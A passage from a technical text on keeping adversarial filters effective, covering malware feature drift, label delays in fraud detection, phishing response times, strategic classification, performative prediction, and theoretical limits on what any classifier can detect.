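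An operator who retrains must also decide whether to keep the old features. New malware brings new program libraries, web addresses and function names, and a filter with a fixed list of features cannot use them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Is It Overkill?* (2023), tested how much this matters using about 311,000 Android apps from 2015 to 2021, roughly a tenth of them malware.

They selected the 20,000 most useful features from the first three months and compared three filters. The first was never retrained. The other two were retrained every month on the previous three months of data and tested on the following month, with every example correctly labeled. One kept the original 20,000 features for all seven years, while the other selected a new 20,000 at each retraining.

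The filter without retraining decayed, while both retrained filters kept a high F1. Their results were almost identical, with the fixed features slightly ahead in the later years. The number of distinct features in the data had grown from about 100,000 to 3.6 million. By the end of 2021 only about 2,100 of the original 20,000 still appeared in any recent app, but these were enough to keep the F1 of the fixed-feature filter high. Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation between the new features and the ones they replaced, though they had suspected that the new ones might merely be duplicates. The result also held with a quarter of the training data, with 10,000 or 50,000 features, and with two other types of classifier.

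They repeated the test on 1.5 million labelled Windows programs from 2017 and 2018. Without retraining, F1 fell by 17 per cent in early 2018. With monthly retraining, fixed and updated features again performed alike. This held even when the filter used only the text strings in each program, which are the features most likely to change.

The exception was DroidEvolver, a system that updates itself after every app and can use its own predictions as labels. With these unreliable labels, its F1 was about 0.6 to 0.7, and adding new features raised it. With correct labels, F1 exceeded 0.8 and new features made almost no difference. The test covered two years, with 1,000 apps a month. Chen and colleagues say the exception needs more study. Since real labels are often late or wrong, the exception may matter more in practice than in the main experiment.

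Chen and colleagues report that "feature-space drift" has little effect. They use the phrase to mean that new features appear in new samples, such as a library that no earlier app contained, not that the features have stopped distinguishing malware from harmless apps. Both retrained filters took their features from the contents of apps that had not been run, and the comparison shows that refreshing the feature list from that source added little. It can't show how much a new source, such as an app's behaviour while running, would have added, or what an adversary who studied the 20,000 features could have done. The features could limit both filters in the same way, and the experiment would not detect it.

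The finding means, though, that an operator who faces ordinary drift and has good labels can update an existing model with a fixed list of features instead of training a new one from scratch each time.

### Malware studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent data confirm that filters decay badly without retraining. Haque and colleagues assembled just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, trained four standard classifiers on the first two years and never updated them. The classifier that performed best at first missed about 2 per cent of malware from the training period, 51 per cent from 2016 and 2017, and 64 per cent from 2018 onwards. Its false positive rate fell from 2.7 to 1.3 per cent, so the threshold had become somewhat stricter. But its AUC also dropped from 0.996 to 0.78, so it had become worse at ranking malware above benign apps, which a lower threshold could not have fixed.

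Performance fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, partly recovered from 2019 to 2022 and fell again in 2024, so a filter's age does not reliably show how much it needs retraining. Of the 1,380 malware families in the collection, only 10 appeared in every year up to 2024. This turnover helps explain why a random split, which lets a filter train on every period, gives such misleading results.

Switching to a different learning algorithm does not seem to remove the need for new data. Sabbah, Jarrar and colleagues compared nine algorithms in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Drift in ML-Based Android Malware Detection* (2025), using several kinds of features, including records of what apps do while running. They found drift throughout and no strong link between its severity and the choice of algorithm, although they left every algorithm on its default settings. Balancing the numbers of harmful and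 harmless training examples only partly helped. Language models given a few labelled examples in their prompts showed promise at detecting malware but did not fully overcome the drift.

To retrain less often, Mishra and Stamp (2025), in *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, retrained only when an automatic detector signalled a change in the data. The detector sorts recent samples into clusters and measures how compact and well separated the clusters are. A large change in this measure from one batch to the next triggers retraining. Accuracy was generally within 1 per cent of that from retraining at regular intervals, with far fewer rounds of retraining.

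*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* extended this work to 400 experiments in August 2026. Its new alarm learns what typical samples look like and tracks the ratio of outliers to typical samples. It generally did better than the clustering alarm, and all the alarms tested came close to the accuracy of regular retraining.

Neither alarm needs labels, which is useful when labels are slow to arrive. But both respond to changes in the features of incoming samples, and an adversary who copies the features of harmless items may change the overall mix very little. An operator who waits for an alarm could miss the attacks that are hardest to detect. Regular checks on a labelled sample would catch them, but these require the labelling that the alarms were meant to avoid.

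## Comparing the adversary's pace with the retraining cycle

An adversary with a new attack keeps the advantage until the operator has labelled examples of it, retrained the filter and put the new version into service, however good that version is. Lowd and Meek hoped that operators would be quicker than spammers. In some other settings, labels arrive so late that the operator has little chance of being quicker than the adversary.

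### A simple model of the race

The *response lag*, L, is the time from the first use of a new attack until an updated filter blocks it. On average,

L = label delay + ½ × retraining interval + rollout time

Labels for a new attack can arrive at any point between two scheduled retrainings, so the average wait for the next retraining is half the interval. Rollout time covers training, testing and deployment. As *When to Retrain* (2026) points out, the old model keeps making decisions throughout.

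Suppose that once the filter blocks an attack, the adversary needs time A to find another that gets through. The two sides then repeat a cycle of length L + A, and the adversary has a working attack for L of it:

exposed share of time = L / (L + A)

The figures below are invented to illustrate the model, with A set at 7 days throughout.

| Setting | Label delay | Retraining interval | Rollout | Response lag L | Exposed share |
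|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud, weekly retraining | 30 days | 7 days | 1 day | 34.5 days | 83% |
| Card fraud, daily retraining | 30 days | 1 day | 1 day | 31.5 days | 82% |
| Card fraud, daily retraining and faster labels | 3 days | 1 day | 1 day | 4.5 days | 39% |
| Spam | 2 hours | 2 hours | 1 hour | 4 hours | 2% |

When labels take a month, retraining seven times as often lowers the exposed share by only slightly more than one percentage point. Getting labels within three days cuts the share by more than half. An operator should therefore find out which part of the lag is longest before paying for more frequent retraining.

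The adversary's average advantage is the exposed share multiplied by the drop in the true positive rate. If a new attack lowers that rate by 50 percentage points until the filter catches up, the average advantage is about 42 points in the first fraud case and about 1 point in the spam case.

The model assumes that attacks arrive at a steady rate, that the updated filter blocks the new attack completely, and that the adversary starts looking for a replacement only when blocked. The last assumption is often too favourable to the defender. An adversary who prepares variants in advance can switch as soon as the filter blocks the current one. A is then zero and the exposed share is 100 per cent, however short the lag. A shorter lag still makes the adversary use up variants faster. The adversary needs about 11 variants a year if the lag is 34.5 days, and about 2,200 if it is 4 hours. Whether the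 adversary can produce that many depends on how hard each one is to make, and on whether training on one variant also teaches the filter to block others.

### Label delay in card fraud

A month is at the short end of recent estimates of how long fraud labels take to arrive. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the delay at 30 to 180 days after the decision. With a delay of 180 days and weekly retraining, the exposed share in the model rises to 96 per cent. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reports that payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before evaluating a fraud model. Large processors also run a new model alongside the old one before they switch, which lengthens the rollout.

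*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) explains the delay using the system of a payments company the researchers worked with. Investigators call the holders of the most suspicious cards and label those transactions quickly, but they can check only a few cards a day. The other labels depend on cardholders, who may not read their statements for weeks. If nobody disputes a transaction within a set period, the company assumes it was genuine. The company retrained its classifier every day, but most labels were "several days (e.g. one month)" old.

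Dal Pozzolo and colleagues measured how much fresher labels would help on about 77 million online card transactions, roughly 0.2 per cent of them fraudulent. In each test, the filter chose the 100 most suspicious cards each day for investigators to check, and its score was the share of those cards that had actually been used fraudulently. The results below are for a label delay of 15 days.

| How the filter was trained | Fraudulent cards among those checked, 2014–15 | Fraudulent cards among those checked, 2013 |
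|---|---|---|
| Once, then never again | 23% | 20% |
| Daily, on labels at least 15 days old | 24% | 24% |
| Daily, on every transaction of the past 15 days, correctly labelled (impossible in practice) | 31% | 27% |
| Daily, on investigators' labels only | 36% | 35% |
| Average of the filters trained on old labels and on investigators' labels | 38% | 38% |

Daily retraining on old labels gained only 1 point over no retraining in the larger dataset and 4 points in the smaller one. With immediate labels for everything, the gains would have been 8 and 7 points. The lag model predicts this pattern, although the test can't separate the fraudsters' changes from changes in how customers shop.

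The filter trained only on investigators' labels did better still, because it learned from cases much like those it had to rank at the top. But it ranked ordinary transactions poorly. In a similar test with a 7-day delay, its AUC on the 2014–15 data was 0.87, against 0.96 for the filter with immediate labels. Pooling both kinds of label in one training set, the simplest way to use them, lost most of the benefit (25 per cent in both periods) because the old labels far outnumbered the investigators' labels. Training two filters and averaging their scores preserved the benefit.

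As with active learning, however, investigators see only the cards that the current filter selects. Their quick labels shorten the lag for variations on known fraud, but they help much less with attacks designed to evade the filter, which get labels only when cardholders complain.

In tests on several streams of changing data, *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) found that a shorter label delay helped on some and hurt on another. An operator can check whether a shorter delay would help their own system by running a test on stored data, hiding each label until a chosen delay has passed, and then repeating the test with a shorter delay.

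### Attacks that end before the filter responds

Many attacks come in bursts, so the share of time exposed can differ greatly from the share of victims exposed. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured this difference for phishing, in which a fake website collects people's passwords. Many phishing pages load images from the site they imitate, so the imitated company can see the visits in its own logs. Oest and colleagues used a large financial company's logs from October 2018 to September 2019, covering 404,628 phishing addresses.

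On average, 21 hours passed between the first victim's visit to a phishing site and the last. Anti-phishing services detected the site almost nine hours after the first visit, 41 per cent of the way through the attack, but 63 per cent of the victims had already visited by then. Browsers then began to warn users, and the warnings took about seven more hours to reach full effect. One hour after detection, the attacks were still 72 per cent as effective as before, and after two hours, 44 per cent.

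These defences relied heavily on lists of known phishing addresses, which services can update far faster than most operators can retrain a classifier. A filter retrained once a week could not have stopped a typical campaign. It could only have helped against later campaigns that worked similarly, so it would have needed to learn what successive sites had in common.

A few campaigns also lasted much longer than average. The largest tenth of attacks accounted for 89 per cent of victims, and the largest campaign lasted 259 days on a single hacked domain, long enough for many rounds of retraining. Its survival suggests that the defences could not observe it properly. Many phishing sites show a harmless page to any visitor that looks like a security scanner, and faster retraining does not help a filter that receives only the harmless page.

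When stolen passwords led to fraud, the fraud came on average 5.2 days after the victim's visit, though sometimes within an hour. A company that recognises its own customers among the visitors can use that time to secure their accounts, instead of waiting a month or more for fraud labels.

More recent studies also follow phishing sites by the minute or hour. *7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) checked 286,237 phishing addresses in 30-minute cycles over five months and concluded that countermeasures need to be faster. *INFERMAL* (2025), a study of domains that criminals register for abuse, checked each address when it was obtained, then repeatedly, starting five minutes after it was blocklisted. These checks were most frequent at first because defenders typically deal with phishing within a day of listing.

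### How Facebook shortened its lag

Stein, Chen and Mangla (2011), in *Facebook Immune System*, described a defence built around response time. They divided each contest with an attacker into four phases:

- *Attack*: the attack is running and Facebook has not detected it.
- *Detect*: Facebook has detected it but is still preparing a response.
- *Defense*: the response works and the attacker has not yet noticed.
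- *Mutate*: the attacker has noticed and is looking for a way around it.

In the lag model, Attack and Detect together make up L, while Defense and Mutate make up A. Facebook tried to shorten L and lengthen A. To lengthen A, it hid its responses from attackers. The owner of a suspected phishing account could still see the messages the account sent, but the intended victims could not. Facebook also preferred features that were harder for attackers to change, such as network addresses instead of wording.

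To shorten L, engineers made it possible to load new features and models without restarting any service. They also got quick labels from users, who marked messages as spam or rejected friend requests. Simple features, such as a count of how often users had posted a link in the past hour, were ready within 15 milliseconds, but features that needed a whole day's data could be a day old. An attack that lasts less than a day may be over before a daily feature reflects it.

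Speed mattered especially because attacks on Facebook could grow exponentially. A phisher who took over one account used it to message the owner's friends and so gained more accounts. Stein and colleagues graphed one attack that Facebook detected in the eighth hour, after which the number of messages fell as owners got their accounts back. If such an attack doubled every hour, stopping it after seven hours instead of eight would halve the total number of messages.

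Stein and colleagues therefore accepted less accurate filters in exchange for earlier ones. They would rather have a 2 per cent false positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, than 1 per cent tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. An operator can apply the same reasoning to lowering the threshold. This does not remove the adversary's advantage at a fixed false positive rate, but it may be worth the extra false positives for a few hours until a retrained filter is ready. If the retrained filter takes a month, the operator has to accept them for a month.

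### Which side moves first

The lag also affects which filter an operator should choose. In game theory, the *leader* commits to a move first, and the *follower* sees that move and replies. Earlier research usually treated the filter as the leader. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) showed in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that which side leads depends on how quickly each side updates.

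If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers have time to find the best disguise against it, so the filter in effect moves first and the spammers respond. If the operator retrains every couple of hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the order reverses, because the filter adapts to each new design almost at once. A sensible spammer then considers how well a design will do against the retrained filter, not the current one.

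A defender who is slower than the adversary should therefore not choose the filter that best fits past attacks. The two aims are:

- best fit to the past: minimise loss(filter, attacks seen so far)
- best after the reply: minimise loss(filter, the adversary's best reply to that filter)

Suppose an operator can choose between two filters with the same false positive rate. The figures are invented, and the averages use the exposed shares from the weekly fraud case and the spam case.

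| Filter | Blocks before the adversary replies | Blocks after the reply | Average, 83% exposed | Average, 2% exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit to past attacks | 95% | 30% | 41% | 93% |
| Chosen for the adversary's reply | 85% | 60% | 64% | 84% |

The filter that looks worse on past attacks is much better for the slow operator but worse for the fast one. With these figures, the two filters do equally well when the exposed share is 25 per cent. Ordinary tests measure only how many attacks each filter blocks before the adversary responds, so a slow operator who relies on them would pick the wrong filter.

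The operator can simulate an adversary to predict its reply, as Li and colleagues did. Zrnic and colleagues studied a method that needs no model of the adversary. The operator deploys a slightly altered filter, waits for the adversary to adapt, measures the loss and adjusts. They proved that, under certain conditions, this method approaches the best filter for a leader, but their simulations ran for 50,000 rounds. An operator who waits a month for labels can't run that many rounds on real traffic.

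Zrnic and colleagues treat the side that updates more often as the faster one and assume it has time to find its best reply before the slower side moves again. Late labels break that assumption for a defender. A bank that retrains every night on month-old labels is responding to last month's fraud, so its response lag is a better guide to which side leads than how often it retrains.

### Why both sides can prefer the adversary to lead

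Zrnic and colleagues proved that, in some common settings, both sides do at least as well when the people trying to manipulate a model lead as when the model's operator leads, and sometimes both do strictly better.

In one example, a model predicts an outcome by multiplying a feature by a weight. The correct weight is 1 if nobody manipulates the feature. People want a high prediction and can inflate the feature by up to 2 units.

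If the model leads, people add the full 2 units for any positive weight it uses. The model's best option is to cut the weight to 1/5. People then gain 2 × 1/5 = 0.4, and manipulation adds 0.4 to the model's loss.

If people lead, they know that the model will reply by cutting the weight to 1/(1 + m²), where m is the amount they add. Their gain is therefore

m / (1 + m²)

which is greatest at m = 1. Adding more would make the model distrust the feature so much that they would lose by it. They add 1 unit, the model sets the weight at 1/2, people gain 0.5, and the added loss is 0.25. Both sides are better off than when the model led, because people manipulate less and the model can make more use of the feature.

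The example depends on a very simple model. If the model could also subtract a constant from every prediction, it could cancel a shift that everyone makes, and the difference would disappear. But Zrnic and colleagues proved a similar result for logistic regression, a standard classifier, when only people with the unfavourable label manipulate their features. Neither side does worse when those people lead, and in some simulated cases both do better.

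The two sides cannot both gain when their interests are exactly opposed, as when every dollar a thief gains is a dollar the bank loses. The follower then never does worse than it would as leader, so the bank's speed still helps the bank but no longer helps the thief. A patient adversary can also manipulate a defender that reacts quickly. Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-sharing drivers who went offline together to trigger surge pricing, then returned to collect the higher fares.

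### When repeated retraining settles down

If the operator and the adversary keep responding to each other, the filter may settle into a form that further retraining leaves alone, or it may keep changing. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, found a condition under which it settles. They write D(θ) for the items that arrive after people have reacted to a model with weights θ. Each retraining then chooses

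θ_next = the weights with the lowest average loss on D(θ_current)

The model is *stable* if retraining returns the weights it already has. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining approaches a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

ε measures how far the incoming data shift when the weights change by one unit. γ is a lower bound on how sharply the training loss curves around its minimum, and a larger γ means that the data determine the best weights more precisely. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the weights change. Roughly, the adversary's reaction to each update must be small compared with how precisely the data determine the best weights.

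Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable weights by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 0.5, the distance after five rounds is at most about 3 per cent of the original distance. If it is 1 or more, in some cases retraining never settles.

Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which retraining never settles, and it is easily adapted to spam filtering. Suppose, as a simplification, that a filter estimates the probability that an email containing a certain word is spam. When the estimate is 0.5 or more, spammers avoid the word, and every email containing it is legitimate. When the estimate is lower, they use the word so heavily that every email containing it is spam. Starting from an estimate of 1, retraining on the latest emails gives 0, then 1, then 0 again, and each estimate is completely wrong once spammers respond. A filter left at 0.5 would have a quarter of the squared error.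 In Dalvi and colleagues' work, a spammer who added words to emails produced the same kind of cycle.

Keeping old data can damp the swings. If the operator in this example gives every past round equal weight, the estimates run 1, 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching 1/2. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proved that training on earlier rounds as well as the latest can make retraining settle in a wider range of cases. A penalty on large model weights can also help, because it raises γ. Both remedies make the filter slower to follow ordinary drift.

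Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender that repeatedly retrained a model on 18,357 loan applicants, who could alter three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines. The model settled within a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly, but when they reacted strongly, its weights moved further and further apart. In a version with only two features, the weights oscillated under strong reactions.

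Filters that block items may not meet the condition. A spammer whose email scores just below the threshold leaves it unchanged, but a slight tightening can make the same spammer rewrite the whole message. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps are common when a decision depends on a threshold, and that a stable model may then not exist. The theory also assumes that the same filter always provokes the same reaction. Adversaries who discover new techniques break that assumption, and a filter that had stabilized can start to fail again.

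A filter can stop changing from one retraining to the next and still perform badly. Perdomo and colleagues proved that a stable model is close to the best available when reactions are weak and γ is large. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructed cases in which the only stable model is the worst possible choice, once people's reactions are taken into account. An operator with a stable filter therefore still has to measure how many current attacks it blocks at the chosen false positive rate.

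## Testing whether any classifier on the same features could work

If a filter still misses most attacks after being retrained on fresh, correctly labelled examples, the operator could pay for more labels, try a larger model or change the features. More labels and a larger model will not help if harmful and harmless items now have nearly the same features. An operator who knew how common each combination of features is in the two groups could quickly calculate the best result any classifier could reach. Operators rarely know this, but a few experiments on stored data can show whether the features are likely to be the problem.

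### The limit for any classifier

Let P(x) be the share of harmful items that have features x, and Q(x) the share of harmless items that have them. A filter blocks some proportion b(x) of the items with features x. Usually b(x) is 0 or 1, but a filter can also block some of these items at random. Subtracting the false positive rate from the true positive rate gives

true positive rate − false positive rate = Σ b(x) [P(x) − Q(x)]

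The sum is largest when the filter blocks every x that is more common among harmful items and nothing else. This largest value is the *total variation distance* between the two groups:

TV = Σ [P(x) − Q(x)], over all x with P(x) > Q(x)

It also equals ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)| over all x, because P and Q each add up to 1 and their differences must cancel out. For every classifier, then,

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

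If the total variation (TV) distance is 0, the two groups have the same distribution of features, and every filter blocks the same share of both. If it is 1, no harmful item has the same features as a harmless one. The result is standard in statistics, and *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) applies it to software that tries to recognise AI-written essays. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) derives an equivalent form: when the two groups are equally common, the lowest possible average error is ½(1 − TV). More training data or a better model can bring a filter's error closer to this limit but not below it.

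Suppose a filter's features sort items into four cells, A to D. The first row of the table shows where harmless items fall, and the other rows show where harmful items fall before and after two different adaptations. All figures are invented.

| Items | A | B | C | D | TV distance from harmless items | Most that any filter can block at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 70% | 15% | 10% | 5% | – | – |
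| Harmful, before adapting | 5% | 10% | 25% | 60% | 70 points | 60% |
| Harmful, imitating harmless items | 65% | 15% | 12% | 8% | 5 points | 8% |
| Harmful, moved mostly to cell C | 5% | 5% | 80% | 10% | 75 points | 40% |

To find the best filter at a given false positive rate, the operator ranks the cells by P(x)/Q(x) and blocks them from the highest ratio down until the filter reaches that rate. Before the adversary adapts, cell D ranks first, with a ratio of 60/5, or 12. It holds 5 per cent of the harmless items, so blocking all of it uses up the allowed false positives and catches 60 per cent of the harmful items.

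When the adversary imitates harmless items, cell D still has the highest ratio, but it now holds only 8 per cent of the harmful items. The old rule is already the best one available, so retraining cannot recover any of the adversary's 52-point advantage.

When the adversary moves to cell C instead, the old rule blocks only 10 per cent of the harmful items. The ratio is now 8 in cell C and 2 in cell D, so a retrained filter would switch to blocking cell C. Because cell C holds 10 per cent of the harmless items, the filter can block only half of the cell, chosen at random, which catches 40 per cent of the harmful items. Retraining would therefore reduce the advantage from 50 points to 20, and removing the remaining 20 would require different features.

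Moving to cell C increased the distance from 70 to 75 points, but the best result at 5 per cent false positives fell from 60 to 40 per cent. The distance measures the filter at its most favourable false positive rate, which here is 15 per cent, the share of harmless items in cells C and D. An operator who allows fewer false positives can get much worse results than the distance suggests.

Even a tiny distance can be enough for reliable detection if the operator can judge many items together. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* cites a proof that this takes on the order of 1/TV² independent samples from the same source. At a distance of 5 points, the operator would need some multiple of 400 emails from one sender. The filter would also need data on which emails share a sender, and the four cells do not contain it.

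### Collisions

The table takes the adversary's new behaviour as given, but a general limit has to cover everything the adversary could do. A *collision* occurs when an adversary can give a harmful item the same features as a harmless one. A filter that makes a definite decision must then get one of the two wrong.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, used collisions to derive a lower bound on any classifier's error. Given equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, the bound comes from pairing as many harmful items as possible with harmless items they collide with, using each item at most once. The filter must make at least one error on every pair, so if the pairs include a share m of the harmful items, its average error is at least m/2. Bhagoji and colleagues also proved that if the pairing is the largest possible, some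 classifier has exactly this error. Each item is used only once because a filter can handle one rare harmless item that resembles thousands of attacks by blocking it and accepting a single false positive.

In the four-cell example, suppose the adversary can move each harmful item by at most one cell. Start with 100 harmless items and 100 harmful ones, distributed as before the adversary adapted:

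- The 5 harmful items in cell A pair with harmless items there.
- The 10 in cell B move to A and pair with harmless items there.
- Of the 25 in cell C, 15 pair with the harmless items in B.
- Of the 60 in cell D, 10 pair with the harmless items in C and 5 with those in D.

That makes 45 pairs, so every filter has an average error of at least 22.5 per cent. The lowest possible error was 15 per cent before the adversary could move anything.

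The limit is tighter at 5 per cent false positives. The adversary can move everything in B to A, everything in C to B, and two thirds of D to C. This leaves 15, 25, 40 and 20 per cent of the harmful items in A, B, C and D respectively, and no filter can block more than 20 per cent of them. A filter can guarantee that 20 per cent by blocking a random third of everything in C and D. The best filter before the attack, which blocked all of D, now catches nothing, because the adversary can move every harmful item in D to C. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, makes the general point that the best classifier for unaltered items need not be the best one under attack.

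Bhagoji and colleagues calculated the limit for images, using 2,000 from each of two classes, such as handwritten 3s and 7s. Their adversary could alter both classes, whereas a spammer can alter only spam. Neural networks that they trained on simulated attacks made more errors than the limit required, and the gap grew as they let the adversary make larger changes. Beyond a certain size of change, training failed altogether. A retrained filter's failure therefore does not prove that the features are useless, since a better decision rule may exist. It would also be a mistake to assume that the features are adequate because a classifier does well without an attack. The network for the digits was 99.9 per cent accurate on unaltered images, but that score did not indicate how accurate any classifier could be under attack.

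*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends these limits to problems with more than two classes and to the error measures engineers usually use in training.

The 2019 limit applies to a classifier that receives the whole image. *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao, 2023) calculates the limit for a classifier that receives only the output of a frozen network. Two items then collide if the adversary can alter them so that the network gives both the same output, even if the altered items still differ.

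One of their examples uses a common network component called a ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Take the points (1, 4) and (9, −5). Without the ReLU, an adversary must move each point about 6 units to make them meet halfway. With it, moving each point 5 units is enough. The first point moves to (4, 0) and the second to (4, −5), and the ReLU turns both into (4, 0). Every classifier that receives the ReLU's output must then classify both points the same way.

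In tests on small images of digits and clothing, the limit worsened at the first layer that compressed the input and again after the ReLU, and narrower layers worsened it further. Networks trained against simulated attacks had better limits than ordinary ones, so retraining the frozen part can help where retraining only the final classifier cannot. The method does not yet cover networks that use attention, as most language models do. A standard attack search found far fewer collisions than the paper's specialised method, so finding few collisions does not show that few exist.

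All these limits count any mathematical rule as a classifier, even one that no computer could apply in time, so a practical filter may do worse.

### Packed malware

Retraining can repair some failures in malware detection but not others. Many antivirus products judge a program from its file, without running it. A *packer* compresses or encrypts a program and adds a routine that restores the program when it runs, so most of the original code is no longer readable in the file. Malware writers use packers to avoid detection, and software companies use them to protect their code from copying.

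For *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (2020), Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues ran 50,724 Windows programs through nine existing packers, which produced about 290,000 usable files. They trained filters on more than 56,000 features of these files, including header fields, text strings and short byte sequences.

Filters trained and tested on files from a single packer did fairly well. Depending on the packer, they flagged 4 to 10 per cent of harmless programs and missed 3 to 9 per cent of malware. The packers left traces of the original programs, such as the size of their stored data, and these traces differed between malware and harmless software.

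The next experiment left each of nine packers out of training in turn and tested the filter on files from that packer. The false positive rate was between 5 and 17 per cent for six of the packers, but 44 per cent for tElock, 47 per cent for PECompact and 83 per cent for kkrunchy. The filter still caught at least 95 per cent of the malware. It misclassified harmless programs because it had learned to rely on version information that most packers keep and kkrunchy removes.

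These failures came from a lack of training examples from the new packer, not from a limit of the features. The filter trained on kkrunchy files alone had a false positive rate of only 9 per cent, so the features still separated most malware from harmless software. An operator could have supplied the missing examples by retraining.

The result was different when Aghakhani and colleagues wrote their own packer, which encrypted the entire program. They trained a filter on 23,858 of these encrypted files, half of them malware, and it classified another 10,226 with 73 per cent accuracy. Almost all of this accuracy came from file size and *entropy*, a measure of how random a file's contents look. The harmless programs in the collection happened to be larger, and encryption did not hide the difference. After the researchers removed these two features and reselected the others from a balanced sample,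 accuracy fell to 50 per cent.

With equal numbers of harmful and harmless test items,

accuracy = ½ (1 + true positive rate − false positive rate)

An accuracy of 73 per cent therefore means a gap of about 45 points between the two rates, and 50 per cent means no gap. A malware writer can pad a file to make it larger, so an operator shouldn't rely on that gap. Without it, more encrypted examples would not have helped, because the filter had already trained on thousands.

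The result applies to complete encryption, not to all packing. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) tested filters on malware from a commercial feed and found that they seemed able to detect programs protected with off-the-shelf packers, but it warned that newer protection tools can be designed specifically to defeat such filters.

### When harmless users share the disguise

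Full encryption hides every feature of a file except that it is encrypted. If only malware writers use a particular packer, a retrained filter can block every file that packer produces. Retraining works against a disguise only if harmless users never use it, or use it so rarely that the operator can accept blocking them.

Suppose every harmful item uses the same disguise, which hides everything else about it, and a share h of harmless items looks the same. If the operator can accept a false positive rate of α, then

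highest possible true positive rate = α / h, or 100 per cent if h is smaller than α

With α at 1 per cent, the filter can block every attack if 0.5 per cent of harmless items share the disguise. If 10 per cent share it, the filter can block at most 10 per cent of attacks, and if half share it, at most 2 per cent.

Packing is common enough among harmless programs for this to matter. In three years of files from an antivirus company's customers, Aghakhani and colleagues found packing in 75 per cent of malware and, at its peak, in 50 per cent of harmless programs. An earlier study they cite, of 3 million downloads, found known packers in 58 per cent of malicious files and 54 per cent of harmless ones. More than half of the 69 packers in that study appeared in both groups. A few appeared only in malware, so a filter could have blocked files packed with them without false positives, at least until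 a legitimate company adopted them.

Commercial products had the same problem. In February 2019 Aghakhani and colleagues submitted packed programs to six antivirus engines that used machine learning on file features. The engines flagged 67 to 92 per cent of the harmless programs, depending on the engine and packer.

A case from July 2019 shows how hard such a filter can be to repair. Security researchers found they could get most malicious files past Cylance, a neural-network antivirus product, by adding certain text to them. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) reports a success rate of about 85 per cent in the researchers' tests and 50 per cent in the company's own. According to Aghakhani and colleagues, the text came from a computer game. Games often hide their code to prevent cheating, much as malware does to avoid detection,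 so the company had to choose between flagging games and trusting files that resembled them.

Cylance went beyond retraining by adding checks for tampering, changing the model to detect when a few features had too much influence, and removing the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected these changes to stop the specific attack and make similar ones harder to find. But it did not expect an "easy solution" and thought attackers could almost certainly still exploit the remaining features.

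Harmless people can share a feature with the items a filter is looking for even when no adversary is involved. Schnell describes a 2023 test in which seven detectors of AI-written text wrongly flagged an average of 61 per cent of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. Much of the error arose because several detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language also tend to use it. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the rate fell to 12 per cent, even though the essays now contained AI-generated text. Another team built detectors for the essays in one standardised exam and separated human writing from ChatGPT's almost perfectly. A feature limit therefore depends on the population and the set of features, so an operator should measure it on the filter's own traffic.

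### A procedure for an operator

An operator usually can't directly calculate the lowest error any classifier could reach on the same features, because real filters have too many possible combinations of features. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2025) compared methods that estimate this error from a sample. The best method needed at least 1,000 items of each class to keep the uncertainty range under 5 percentage points, and 2,500 with only four features. Spam and malware filters can have thousands of features.

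The operator can instead try to beat the current filter under progressively better conditions. After resetting the threshold, as in the check for a misplaced threshold, the steps are:

1. Refit the filter on labelled items from after the attack began, and test it on later items at the same false positive rate.
2. Repeat the refit with different amounts of training data, and plot the results as a *learning curve*.
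3. Try a stronger type of model on the same features.
4. Ask people to classify a sample of items using only the filter's inputs, then using everything available.
5. Let an adversary respond to the best filter so far, refit, and repeat.

Success in any of the first three steps proves that the features can support at least that result against the current attack. For example, if a classifier achieves a true positive rate of 70 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent on a large enough test set, the distance between the groups must be at least 69 points. Failure proves much less, because another classifier might succeed, but the case for a feature limit gets stronger with each serious attempt that fails.

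The learning curve distinguishes a shortage of labels from other causes. The table shows two invented filters at a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

| New attacks in the training data | Attacks blocked, filter 1 | Attacks blocked, filter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 31% | 31% |
| 500 | 42% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 38% |
| 2,000 | 61% | 38% |

With 250 training examples, the two filters look the same. Filter 1 gains about 10 points each time the training data doubles, so its operator should pay for more labels. Filter 2 has stopped improving, and more labels of the same kind are unlikely to help. With 400 attacks in the test set, each of these figures is uncertain by about 5 points, so the operator should look at the whole curve rather than a single step.

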